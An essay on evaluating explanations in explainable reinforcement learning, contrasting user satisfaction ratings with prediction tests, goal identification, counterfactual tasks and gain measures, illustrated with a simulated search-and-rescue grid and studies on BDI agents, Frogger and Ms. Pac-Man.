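# Whether explanations of agent behaviour help users understand what the agent actually does

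## What an agent is, and what it means to understand one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions one after another, such as a delivery robot or a program that plays Pac-Man. Many agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually changes to collect more reward. Nobody specifies this behaviour in advance, and people who work alongside the agent or investigate its failures often cannot tell why it acted as it did. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to help by explaining the agent's actions with pictures, video clips or ordinary sentences. They have tested whether these explanations help people understand the agent, but the tests differ, largely because "understand" can mean more than one thing.

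### The search-and-rescue grid

The running example is a simulated disaster site from *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Two agents, an engineer who can clear rubble and a medic who can rescue victims, work in a grid of 20 rooms, four across and five down. On each move, an agent either steps into the next room to the north, south, east or west, or stays where it is and does its job. Rubble may hide a victim, whom the medic cannot rescue until the engineer has cleared the rubble, but both agents can walk through a room that contains it. Each agent sees only the room it is in, but remembers the rooms it has visited and immediately shares what it finds. Rooms are identified by two numbers, the first counting eastwards and the second southwards from room (0, 0) in the north-west corner.

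The state is the situation at one moment. In the grid, it consists of the positions of the two agents, the rubble and victims found so far, and a record of which rooms the agents have explored. Five yes-or-no entries per room (explored, victim, rubble, engineer, medic) are enough to record all this, which makes 100 entries for the whole site. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes the true condition of the world from the information an agent holds about it, though authors often merge the two for simplicity. The two differ in the grid, because a victim under uncleared rubble is in the world but not yet in the state.

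A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. The usual notation is a = π(s), where s is the state, π the policy and a the action. A policy covers every state that could come up, including those in which nobody has watched the agent.

Reward is the number that training is meant to increase. In an earlier version of the site, with 4 or 14 rooms, Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the team 10 points for each victim healed. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, healing a victim on the next move is worth the full 10 points and healing one ten moves later is worth about 3.5, so of two otherwise equal policies, the one that heals victims sooner scores higher.

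In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) treat an agent's overall goal as the reward function it maximises. They trained several agents on the same Ms. Pac-Man game with different rewards. One agent gained a point for every dot it ate. Another lost half a point for every moment it stayed alive, so its best course was to die quickly. But an onlooker who knows only the reward cannot tell what an agent will do. For example, Guo and colleagues' trained team averaged only 10 of the 20 available points in the 14-room site, which had two victims to heal.

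An agent's next goal, which researchers also call a sub-goal, is the nearest thing it is working towards, such as one piece of rubble, one victim or one unexplored room. It falls between a single move and the overall goal. Suppose the engineer steps south into room (0, 1), and an observer says that it is heading for the rubble in room (0, 4). If the engineer then turns east and clears the rubble in room (1, 1), the observer was right that it was after rubble but wrong about which rubble was its next goal.

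This middle level matters because an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its overall goal, and a separate explanation for each would overwhelm anyone. It is also the hardest level to specify. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the field has no agreed definition of a sub-goal, and they know of no objective method for finding an agent's "true" one. Researchers may have to label each state by hand with a sub-goal that fits what the agent did.

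### Three strategies and an ambiguous move

Zhang and colleagues avoided that difficulty in their 2025 experiments by writing the policies for the engineer and medic agents by hand. They therefore know for certain each agent's goal in every state and can check an explanation against it. However, these agents are simpler than the trained networks that such explanations are ultimately meant to describe.

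The agents can follow three strategies. Under Search, they explore every room before they go back for rubble and victims. Under Rescue, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under Fixed, they walk a set route and ignore rubble, victims and unexplored rooms.

The policies' names vary between papers. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calls Search "Explore" and Rescue "Exploit". *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), published a few months earlier, labels the explore-first policy "sub-optimal". Its fixed policy always goes north.

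Search and Rescue often produce the same move. In an ambiguous state, the agent's current action fits both strategies, but its next action will depend on which one it is following. The researchers designed the site so that such states would occur. In their illustration, the engineer is in room (1, 0), in the top row, and moves east. Suppose that the medic has already found rubble in room (2, 1) and that nobody has yet been in room (3, 0). Under either strategy, the engineer first goes east to (2, 0). Under Rescue, it then turns south to reach the rubble, while under Search it continues east to the unexplored room and leaves the rubble for later. Someone who has seen only the first move can't tell which strategy the engineer is following.

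### Why people need an explanation in the first place

A hand-written strategy is easy to look up, but training typically produces a neural network, a large collection of numbers that turns the entries of the state into a choice of action through many rounds of arithmetic. Those numbers may contain something like "clear rubble first", but it isn't written in any line of the program. Gyevnar and Towers note that nobody can run through a network in their head the way a person can run through a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

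Specialists can partly understand an agent by examining its internal workings. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares of a small grid. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board, and the researchers inspected every one by hand. Many of the channels hold the network's plan. Each of these is assigned a direction (up, down, left or right), and a high number on a square means that a box which reaches that square will move in that direction. When the researchers overwrote the channels for box movement, they changed the network's next move in about 86% of trials.

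That is impressive work on a very small system, and its authors still call it partial. They found no clear pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

Researchers disagree about whether the approach will work on much larger networks. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of such networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Cammarata is far more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, specialists' work will be much easier, but a rescue coordinator with a robot in the next room would still need a shorter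 explanation than an account of its neurons.

A natural-language explanation is the shorter thing. It usually covers a single action. It names the move, picks out the few facts about the state that supposedly mattered, and says what the agent is trying to reach. In the studies by Zhang and colleagues a language model writes the text, working from a simplified copy of the policy or from examples of the agent's past moves. For the engineer's step east, an explanation might read:

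> The engineer is going east because there is rubble in room (2, 1) and this takes it one room closer. It seems to clear rubble as soon as someone finds it.

The text is short and clear, and every fact in it about the rooms is correct. The reason it gives is correct if the engineer is following Rescue but false if it is following Search, and a reader can't tell which from the wording.

### Three things "understanding" can mean

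Someone who reads those two sentences and says "now I understand" might mean that they follow the text, seeing what it claims and how the reason is supposed to lead to the move. They might also mean that they can now predict where the engineer will go next. Or they might mean that they know which facts about the state its choice depends on, and what it would have done had those facts been different. These kinds of understanding usually occur together when we deal with other people, so it is easy to take one as a sign of the rest. With the engineer, a reader can have one kind of understanding without the others.

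First, a reader can follow the text of an explanation and still be wrong about the agent. Suppose the engineer is on Search and the reader is given the explanation about rubble. The reader understands every word and expects the engineer to turn south at room (2, 0). The engineer continues east instead, and the reader is wrong about both the next move and the reason for the last one.

A person can also predict what an agent will do without knowing why it does it. If the engineer follows a fixed route up and down a column of rooms, someone who has watched for a while can predict with some confidence that it will go north again, and that it will turn round at the top row because there is nowhere further to go. They may have no idea why it paces, or may wrongly think it is looking for something, and still predict well.

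Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in *Understanding Your Agent*, although their predictor was a language model, not a person. Given examples of the Fixed agents' past moves, the model predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time, but it identified the strategy in only 5% of cases and never identified the reason for the next action.

The same experiment produced the reverse case when the researchers gave the language model the rules that a simplified copy of the policy had applied to the current move. The model recognised in 80% of cases that the agent was walking a set route, but it predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time, because those rules concerned the current move and contained little about the next one. To predict an action from how an agent decides, a person also needs to know the state. For example, someone who knows that the engineer is on Search, and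 exactly how Search works, cannot say where the engineer will go without knowing which rooms the medic has already explored.

An account of how an agent decides can also be too hard for people to follow. In the instructions for their language model, Zhang and colleagues include a sample list of the rules behind one step east by the engineer. Most of its 32 entries describe what is absent, such as rubble from one room or the engineer from another. All 32 may have played a part in the choice, but few readers would finish the list with a clear idea of why the engineer moved.

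Definitions in the field tend to combine these meanings. Towers and colleagues start from a definition of explainability that requires both an accurate description of a model's inner workings and a presentation that users can understand. This covers how the agent decides and whether people can follow the text of an explanation, but not whether they can anticipate what the agent will do. Yet Towers and colleagues also note that when researchers have tested what users can do with an explanation of an agent, they have mostly asked them to predict its next action.

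Each meaning implies a different test for an explanation. If understanding means following the text, users are the right judges, and researchers should ask them whether the explanation makes sense. If it means anticipating the agent, an explanation works only when its readers then predict the agent's behaviour correctly. If it means knowing how the agent decides, the explanation must match the process that produced the action, regardless of how clear users find it or how well they predict what the agent will do.

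## The view that users should judge whether an explanation makes sense

The main argument for letting users judge explanations is that people write explanations for other people, and an explanation that its readers cannot follow does not help them, however accurately it describes the agent. If a rescue coordinator asks why the engineer went east and receives Zhang and colleagues' list of 32 rule entries, she knows at once whether it has helped her, and no researcher is in a better position to judge that.

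Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that whether a statement explains anything depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. Someone who wants to know what the engineer just did needs a different explanation from someone who wants to know what to do when something goes wrong, and each can say whether they got the explanation they needed.

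Miller's 2019 survey of what people look for in explanations also supports this view. As Merhout and Inclezan (2026) summarise it in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Miller describes explanation as partly a social process, in which one person gives another enough information to understand the causes of an event. The listener then has to work out which cause best accounts for the event. Merhout and Inclezan conclude that it is up to the listener to decide whether an explanation is sufficient.

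Miller also stresses that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some alternative they had in mind, even if they don't mention the alternative. According to the rubble explanation, stepping east from room (1, 0) brings the engineer closer to room (2, 1). This answers the coordinator's question if she expected a step west, but not if she expected a step south, because room (1, 1) is just as close to the rubble as room (2, 0). Only the coordinator knows which alternative she had in mind.

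If explanation is a kind of conversation, it should also follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation: say what you believe to be true, say the right amount, be relevant and be clear. A listener can judge immediately whether an explanation is suitably detailed, relevant and clear, but not whether it is true, unless she already knows how the agent works and so hardly needs the explanation.

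### Questions, choices and scales

The simplest way to collect users' judgements is a single question, such as "Does this explanation make sense?" Researchers can also show people two explanations of the same action and ask which one they prefer, and how strongly. Some let people see the agent's later state before they choose, so they can check the explanations against it.

An agreement scale is a set of statements that users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Hoffman and colleagues wrote a widely used one for satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The first of its eight items reads "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works", and others concern detail, completeness, usefulness and whether the user can judge when to trust the system. For trust, they adapt a scale from research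 on drivers learning to use cruise control. One question is "Are the actions of the [tool] predictable?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and they can choose 7 without having predicted any of the tool's actions.

To test the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 practitioners at a research meeting which of nine draft items were essential, and dropped an item about irrelevant details that many found confusing. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. This gap was large, but with so few raters it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

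The bad versions were sparse and also contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so the experiment cannot show whether raters marked them down because they were false or because they were sparse. According to the bad account of hurricane forecasting, for example, computers look up past hurricanes that began in the same place and pick the most common path. This is easy to follow but wrong, since the computers simulate the atmosphere.

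### Goals, beliefs and pancakes

Many studies that rely on ratings concern belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Unlike a trained network, a BDI agent works with reasons that its programmers wrote down. It has beliefs about its situation, desires (goals to achieve) and intentions (goals and plans it has committed to). Its goals form a tree in which a main goal, such as making pancakes, branches into sub-goals and finally into single actions. People commonly explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and goals, so a program can produce a natural-sounding explanation from the parts of the tree closest to the action.

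In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues studied which parts to use in an explanation. They gave 30 people who knew how to make pancakes explanations for 11 actions of a simulated cook. Ten people saw the goal directly above each action, ten saw the belief that made the action possible, and ten saw the next goal or action. If the engineer were a BDI agent on the Rescue strategy, the three explanations for its step east would be that it wants to clear the rubble in room (2, 1), that it believes there is rubble there, and that it is about to turn south.

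Each person rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness and naturalness. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, report the average usefulness scores for ten of the actions, sorted by how each action serves the goal above it:

| The action is | Goal above it | Enabling belief | Next goal or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of several necessary steps, in any order | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
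| one of several necessary steps, in a fixed order | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| one option out of several | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Explanations that gave the goal above the action scored highest for steps in a fixed order and for choices between options. For steps in any order, explanations that gave the next goal or action scored slightly higher. These are small differences between groups of ten, and even the highest-rated explanations scored close to 3, the middle of the scale. A single goal or belief may have been too little. When the participants could pick their own explanations from the cook's goal tree, they chose 1.7 elements on average, often a belief together with a goal.

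Users who judge whether an explanation makes sense can identify explanations that are true but useless. Harbers and colleagues give the example "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop". It correctly names the goal directly above the action, but nobody learns anything from it. In such cases, they recommend giving the goal one level higher, which here is buying ingredients.

Harbers and colleagues also found that the best explanation depends on the reader. In an experiment on firefighting, 20 people with no experience of the task chose the belief as the explanation 85% of the time when the action was one of several options. Eight navy instructors, judging explanations of a fire aboard a ship, mostly chose goals, although they saw no actions that were one of several options. The researchers suggest that newcomers can often guess a firefighter's goal but not the facts behind a particular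 move. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, have since examined which user characteristics affect how useful people find a robot's beliefs and goals as explanations. If readers differ this much, researchers can't identify a good explanation without asking them.

But the pancake study measured only which explanations people considered useful. Participants did not have to predict what the cook would do next, and for two of the three kinds of action, the only explanations that stated this outright were the least popular. Harbers and colleagues planned to compare how well trainees understood a scenario with and without explanations, which would have tested whether the users' judgements were right.

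### A robot cook and a rescue drone

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) bases an algorithm on the idea that people ask "why this rather than that?" Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card to get free coffee from the kitchen, which requires a card. The full answer to "why?" has six parts. The agent wants kitchen coffee, has its own card, could have borrowed a colleague's, can't use the machine in Ann's office because she is out, prefers its own card to a borrowed one, and prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one, the algorithm removes the parts that apply equally to both options. The remaining explanation is that the agent has its own card and prefers to use it.

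Winikoff tested contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer, so it saved the user more reading as the full explanation grew.

To find out whether people liked the shorter answers, Winikoff showed them three situations with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations, and a third no explanation. When the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, the contrastive version was "I did this because I do not have a mixer." The full version added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes. Participants rated the quality of the explanations using the satisfaction items from *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of Hoffman and colleagues' report. They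 also said how much they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. At the end, everyone saw both versions for each situation and chose between them.

Winikoff kept 104 of the 161 respondents, about 35 per group. Winikoff excluded most of the others for failing attention checks, but excluded 27 because their answers to the short and long questions about trust in the same system disagreed too much. Those 27 were about one in five of the people who had passed the checks, which suggests that such ratings may not be very steady.

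The users preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full explanation in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Their quality ratings didn't differ significantly in any of the six. Yet people who had received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more, with median scores of 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, against 3.0 to 3.2 for full explanations. Anyone who wants users to decide which explanation is better therefore has to choose whether to rely on their preferences, quality ratings or trust scores.

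People who received no explanation gave median trust scores of 3.33 and 3.5, slightly but not significantly higher than the scores for full explanations. In two situations, they were also significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing. In one of these, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula once the first side was ready, an action that hardly needs explaining. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust and confidence.

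All these outcomes are ratings, including the one for how well people understood the system. That rating favoured contrastive explanations in only one situation. The systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so greater trust was appropriate, but the experiment could not show whether the same explanations would have made people trust a robot that was making a mistake. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only where the trust is justified.

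Two of the full explanations referred to a task "to guide the first responder", although the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies. This may just be a loosely named goal in the tree, and the contrastive versions left it out. People did not rate the full explanation significantly lower for quality in either case. The groups were small enough that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but the result gives no sign that satisfaction ratings reflect such a mismatch.

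### Why Howard didn't get the day shift

Merhout and Inclezan's agent draws up hospital schedules. It has 20 rules, most of them nurses' preferences, and receives penalty points for breaking them. An understaffed shift adds at least six points and a nurse's unmet preference adds three. To explain a decision, the program works out a new schedule in which that decision must be reversed, and reports which rule the new schedule breaks. When a user asks why a nurse named Zelda had 3 February off, the program answers that any schedule without that day off would break the rule that her first weekly day off must be a Saturday.

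Merhout and Inclezan showed 12 people this explanation and a second one, about why a nurse named Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February. For each explanation, nine people said without qualification that it made sense. Two others had to reread Zelda's, and one said it did not make sense. The other three had to reread Howard's. At least ten people rated their understanding of each explanation 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

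All 12 users surveyed could make sense of Howard's explanation, but five said it did not provide enough information to understand the agent's behaviour. The survey was small, but its users distinguished between following an explanation and understanding the agent, which a researcher would have missed by asking only whether the explanation made sense.

Howard's explanation also had a problem that the participants could not have noticed. According to the text, all possible schedules with Howard on the day shift would violate the agent's rules. It gave the example of a nurse named Yanni, who would lose her preferred shift. But there were too many schedules for the program to check them all, so it stopped after five seconds without a better result and treated the latest schedule it had found as the best. The text ended with a note that other schedules might break different rules, but it didn't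 mention that one might break none. The claim may well be true, but asking participants whether the explanation makes sense could not reveal that the program hadn't established it.

### Reasons borrowed from human players

In *Rationalization* (2018), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues deliberately did not require explanations to reflect the agent's actual reasons. Their agent plays a version of Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and collected 225 moves, each paired with a comment. They used these to write rules for generating similar sentences, and trained a neural network to translate a situation and a move into such a sentence. The network received no information about how the agent chose the move. It produced a sentence suited to the situation 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how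 crowded the map was.

Ehsan and colleagues then asked 53 adults to imagine that they were confined to a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. Participants watched videos of three robots that moved identically and differed only in how they explained their moves. One gave the human-sounding reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values it assigned to its options. In half the videos the robots failed. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfied they were with each one's explanation, and said why.

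Participants most often ranked the robot that gave human-sounding reasons first, and the one that gave numbers came last. They liked that the top-ranked robot told them what it was doing and why. One wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another felt able to get into its mind. But the reasons reflected the thinking of people who had played Frogger. The agent might have chosen its moves on similar grounds or entirely different ones, and participants would have seen the same videos and read the same sentences either way.

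The preferred robot also had an easy comparison, because neither of the others gave a reason in words. The result shows that people prefer a reason in plain language to a move with no explanation or a row of numbers, though some complained that the preferred robot talked too much. Ehsan and colleagues wanted explanations that were quick and accessible, and acknowledged that these might need more accurate ones alongside them. They also proposed adding increasing numbers of errors to the sentences to find out when users' confidence would start to fall.

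### What ratings are good for

Defenders of ratings can accept most of these criticisms. Ratings take little work to collect. Merhout and Inclezan asked 12 people three short questions and learned that many readers wanted more information about Howard. One participant told them to replace the note at the end with all the reasons for the decision. A test of prediction takes more work, because researchers have to prepare situations, record what the agent does in them and score the answers.

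Ratings also help identify text that people struggle to read. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which users became less satisfied as explanations grew more complex. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), which covers 30 scenarios, low satisfaction was more common where people found an explanation much too simple or much too complex. Those explanations described what would have had to be different for another outcome, not why an agent acted, but there is little reason to expect readers of agent explanations to be more patient. Using ratings to drop texts people can't follow before running a more expensive test saves time, and I see no serious objection to it.

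Satisfaction also matters because it affects whether people use the system. A coordinator who finds the engineer's explanations tiresome will stop reading them, and then their accuracy makes no difference. But this reason applies equally to explanations that are pleasant and wrong, such as the one about rubble when the engineer is on Search.

In Hoffman and colleagues' model, good and satisfying explanations help users form an accurate picture of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better work with it. They present this as a hypothesis and recommend measuring each part separately. A high satisfaction rating is evidence that a user understands the agent only to the extent that the hypothesis is true. Researchers can't test the hypothesis with ratings alone and must also find out whether satisfied users can predict what the agent will do.

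## The view that understanding must show in correct predictions

Users who feel that they understand an agent can check by predicting what it will do next and then watching. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to judge explanations by checks of this kind. They argue that ratings measure only what users think of an explanation, not whether it works for its intended purpose and audience. They call an explanation's ability to affect what people do its actionability. If the rescue coordinator reads why the engineer went east and then sends the medic to the wrong room, the explanation has failed, even if she rated it 5 out of 5. Answers to rating questions may also depend on the wording and on who takes part, which makes studies hard to repeat, whereas a prediction that the engineer will turn south can be checked against what the engineer did.

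The idea was applied to machine learning models before it was applied to agents. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticised researchers for largely relying on "you'll know it when you see it" when they called a model interpretable. They proposed several experiments, including forward simulation, in which people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. They have to match the model even where it is wrong, so someone who works out that the engineer ought to go south gets no credit if it goes east.

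Few researchers have tested their explanations on people. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues, who found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found them in 55 of 238, almost the same share. Both counts include studies that collected only ratings.

### Predicting the next action

In the simplest test, researchers show people a state s and an explanation of the agent's policy π, and ask which action π(s) the agent will take. The score is the share of correct answers. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate this with a small grid world in which a soldier protects villagers from skeletons. A participant who has studied explanations of the soldier's behaviour chooses between north, south, east, west and attack. The correct answer is north, towards a villager threatened by a skeleton. Researchers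 can set up this test for almost any agent, because they only have to run its policy on some states and record the actions. They can also ask for the next several actions, or for the action the agent ranks lowest.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) ran the test with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings and fight. The 120 participants watched five clips of an agent playing, and three of the four groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then watched eight new ten-second clips and chose between three descriptions of the agent's next action, or answered "I don't know". In four clips, the agent acted for reasons that had come up earlier, but with different numbers. The other four required participants to combine reasons from separate clips.

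A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" one and a wrong answer none. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16, while someone who guessed among the three actions would average about 5. To check whether this had distorted the results, the researchers recalculated the scores with no points for "I don't know", and no group's average moved by more than 0.1.

Next-action prediction is hard to use when an agent has too many possible actions to list. It can also give a correct explanation a low score. In one of their 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues had a language model explain moves by a Rescue agent and then predict its next action. When the agent's current move would take it to its goal, all 20 explanations identified the strategy and the goal correctly, but the model predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 80% when the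 goal was further away. As with the Fixed agents, an accurate explanation of the current move contained little information about the next one.

### Predicting the next sub-goal

Researchers can instead ask users what the agent will try to achieve in its next few actions. For the soldier, the options might be to cross the nearest bridge, kill the skeleton in front of it or go to the skeletons' cave. The advantages, according to Gyevnar and Towers, are that the question suits long tasks and that an explanation can mention the next action or the overall goal without revealing the answer.

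It is hard to decide which answer is correct, because neither a trained policy nor a reward function contains a list of sub-goals. Researchers can look at what the agent did next, but its moves usually fit several sub-goals. Suppose a trained engineer agent walks from room (1, 0) to (2, 0), turns south into (2, 1) and clears the rubble there. Its sub-goal in room (1, 0) could have been to reach (2, 0), to clear the rubble, or to free a victim for the medic, and a user could reasonably defend any of these answers.

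An agent's later actions can also be a poor guide to its earlier goal. An engineer might set out for the rubble in room (0, 4) but first clear a nearer piece that the medic discovers while the engineer is on its way. If researchers infer the engineer's sub-goal from the rubble it cleared first, they will mark down a user who correctly said it was heading for (0, 4).

Hand-written policies like Zhang and colleagues' avoid the problem. Researchers might sometimes read a plan from inside a trained agent, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their small Sokoban network, but for most agents the labels remain a matter of judgement.

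Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, asked participants a question whose answer could be checked. The 26 participants taught a simulated robot to cross a grid with a preferred destination and a less preferred one. They then predicted, from five starting positions, whether the robot would end up at the preferred destination, the other one or neither. They also predicted single actions and rated their certainty in every answer. The researchers found the correct answers by running the robot's policy from each position. The destination question works well when a robot has two places to stop. But it measures where the robot ends up, so a robot that gets stuck on its way to the preferred destination counts as reaching neither.

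### Identifying the goal

The correct answer is easier to establish when the question is about the agent's whole task. Researchers can train agents on different rewards, then show users a state with an explanation of one agent's behaviour and ask which goal on a list that agent was trained to pursue. Towers and colleagues did this in Ms. Pac-Man with four goals. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and users did little better with most of the explanations tested.

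Other studies have varied the question. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offered only two possible goals, eating the ghost or eating all the food, so guessing would succeed half the time. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants selected up to two objects as the most important to an agent's strategy, from a list that included Pacman, ghosts, pills and cherries. Every agent relied heavily on Pacman's position, so participants received the point for Pacman whether or not they selected it.

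Goal identification takes a lot of preparation because someone must design and train an agent for every goal on the list. The goals must also lead to visibly different behaviour. Users often mistook the agent that ate dots for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts. Towers and colleagues also noticed that their agents sometimes made poor moves for the goals they were trained on, and a user who interprets such a move sensibly may name the wrong goal.

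### Naming the change that would alter the action

Researchers can also ask users what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Users see a state s and look for a changed state s′ in which the policy π gives a different action, or a particular one. They choose from a list of changes or edit the state on screen, and the researchers run the policy on the edited state to see whether the action changes.

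Suppose the engineer is in room (2, 0), the site's only rubble is to the south in (2, 1), and the only unexplored room is to the east, (3, 0). On Search, the engineer goes east. Removing the rubble makes no difference, but marking (3, 0) as explored sends it south. On Rescue, the engineer goes south. Marking (3, 0) as explored makes no difference, but removing the rubble sends it east. A user who names the right change has identified the fact that the engineer's choice depends on, so this test comes closest to measuring whether users understand how the agent decides.

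Checking whether a user has found the smallest change is harder. A researcher would have to consider about four million altered states to confirm that no change to fewer than five of the site's 100 yes-or-no entries would alter the action, although many of those states are impossible, such as one with the engineer in two rooms.

The test also favours explanations that already describe what would have led to a different action, because users only have to repeat them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the task by showing people an edited input and asking them to predict the model's output, partly because such predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than users' own edits. Researchers now commonly use "counterfactual simulation" for this reversed task, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does.

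### How much the explanation added

A score on any of these tests means little until researchers know how people would have done without the explanation. The basic measure is the difference:

gain = P(correct | state, explanation) − P(correct | state)

The first term is the probability that someone who sees both the state and the explanation answers correctly. The second is the same probability for someone who sees only the state. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this difference in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* to evaluate explanations of language models' answers, and it applies equally well to agents.

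In an invented example, the engineer is in the top row and cannot go north, so it has four possible actions: go east, south or west, or stay and clear rubble. In each of three states, 60% of people predict its action correctly after reading an explanation.

| State | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four actions look equally likely | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
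| There is rubble in the engineer's room, and most people expect it to clear it | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Nearly everyone expects the right action, but the explanation suggests another | 80% | 60% | −20 points |

In the first state, the explanation more than doubled the number of correct answers. In the second, the action was obvious to most people and the explanation added nothing. In the third, the explanation misled some people who would otherwise have been right. A researcher who reported only the 60% would judge the three explanations equally good.

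When most people predict correctly without an explanation, even an excellent one cannot produce a large gain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the gain by the room left for improvement, 1 − P(correct | state). In the first state above, this gives 35/75, or about 0.47. A rise from 90% to 95% gives 0.5, although the gain is only five points. The adjusted figure becomes unstable when there is very little room for improvement. If 19 out of 20 people are right without an explanation, one more correct answer gives a perfect score of 1 and one fewer gives −1.

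Gain also depends on the agent. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model to follow rules it had stated. Even an observer who couldn't see the rules then predicted its behaviour more accurately (78.5%, up from 73.0%), which left less for the explanations to add. A low gain can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the agent is easy to predict without one.

Researchers can estimate the two probabilities by comparing separate groups or by testing the same people twice. Hase and Bansal's users studied 16 examples of a model's behaviour without explanations and predicted its output for new cases. They then reread the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. Testing the same people twice removes differences between groups, but some people may do better the second time because they have had longer to think.

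### Scoring well without understanding

An explanation can give away the answer. The one about rubble begins "The engineer is going east", so anyone who reads it can say what the engineer does in that state. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one explanation gives an average value of 9.84 if the agent goes up and 9.66 if it goes down, so a reader can predict the agent's direction just by picking the larger number. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, one kind of explanation listed the rewards an agent expected over its next 40 steps. Only the agent trained to lose a life had negative rewards, so users could recognise it by the minus signs without knowing anything about how it played.

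Researchers usually explain some cases and test people on others, so that the explanations don't give away the answers. Hase and Bansal did this after finding three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases they explained. *RACCER* (2023) applied the same separation to agents by having users study ten states and predict actions in a later phase. If researchers instead test people on the explained action, the explanation can't mention that action, and Gyevnar and Towers point out that some explanations need to mention it.

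Hase and colleagues don't regard revealing the answer as a fault in itself. They estimated that about 85% of the explanations written by people in one dataset, and 97% in another, revealed it. They separate the explanations that reveal the answer on their own from those that don't, calculate the average gain in each group, and give the two averages equal weight. If 80 explanations reveal the answer and have an average gain of 50 points, while 20 don't and have no gain, the plain average is 40 points but the adjusted score is 25.

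Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that an unadjusted score can be badly misleading. They asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts, and replaced the classifier's category names with labels such as "Class_0". An "explanation" that only revealed which category each label stood for scored higher than all the real explanation methods of its type.

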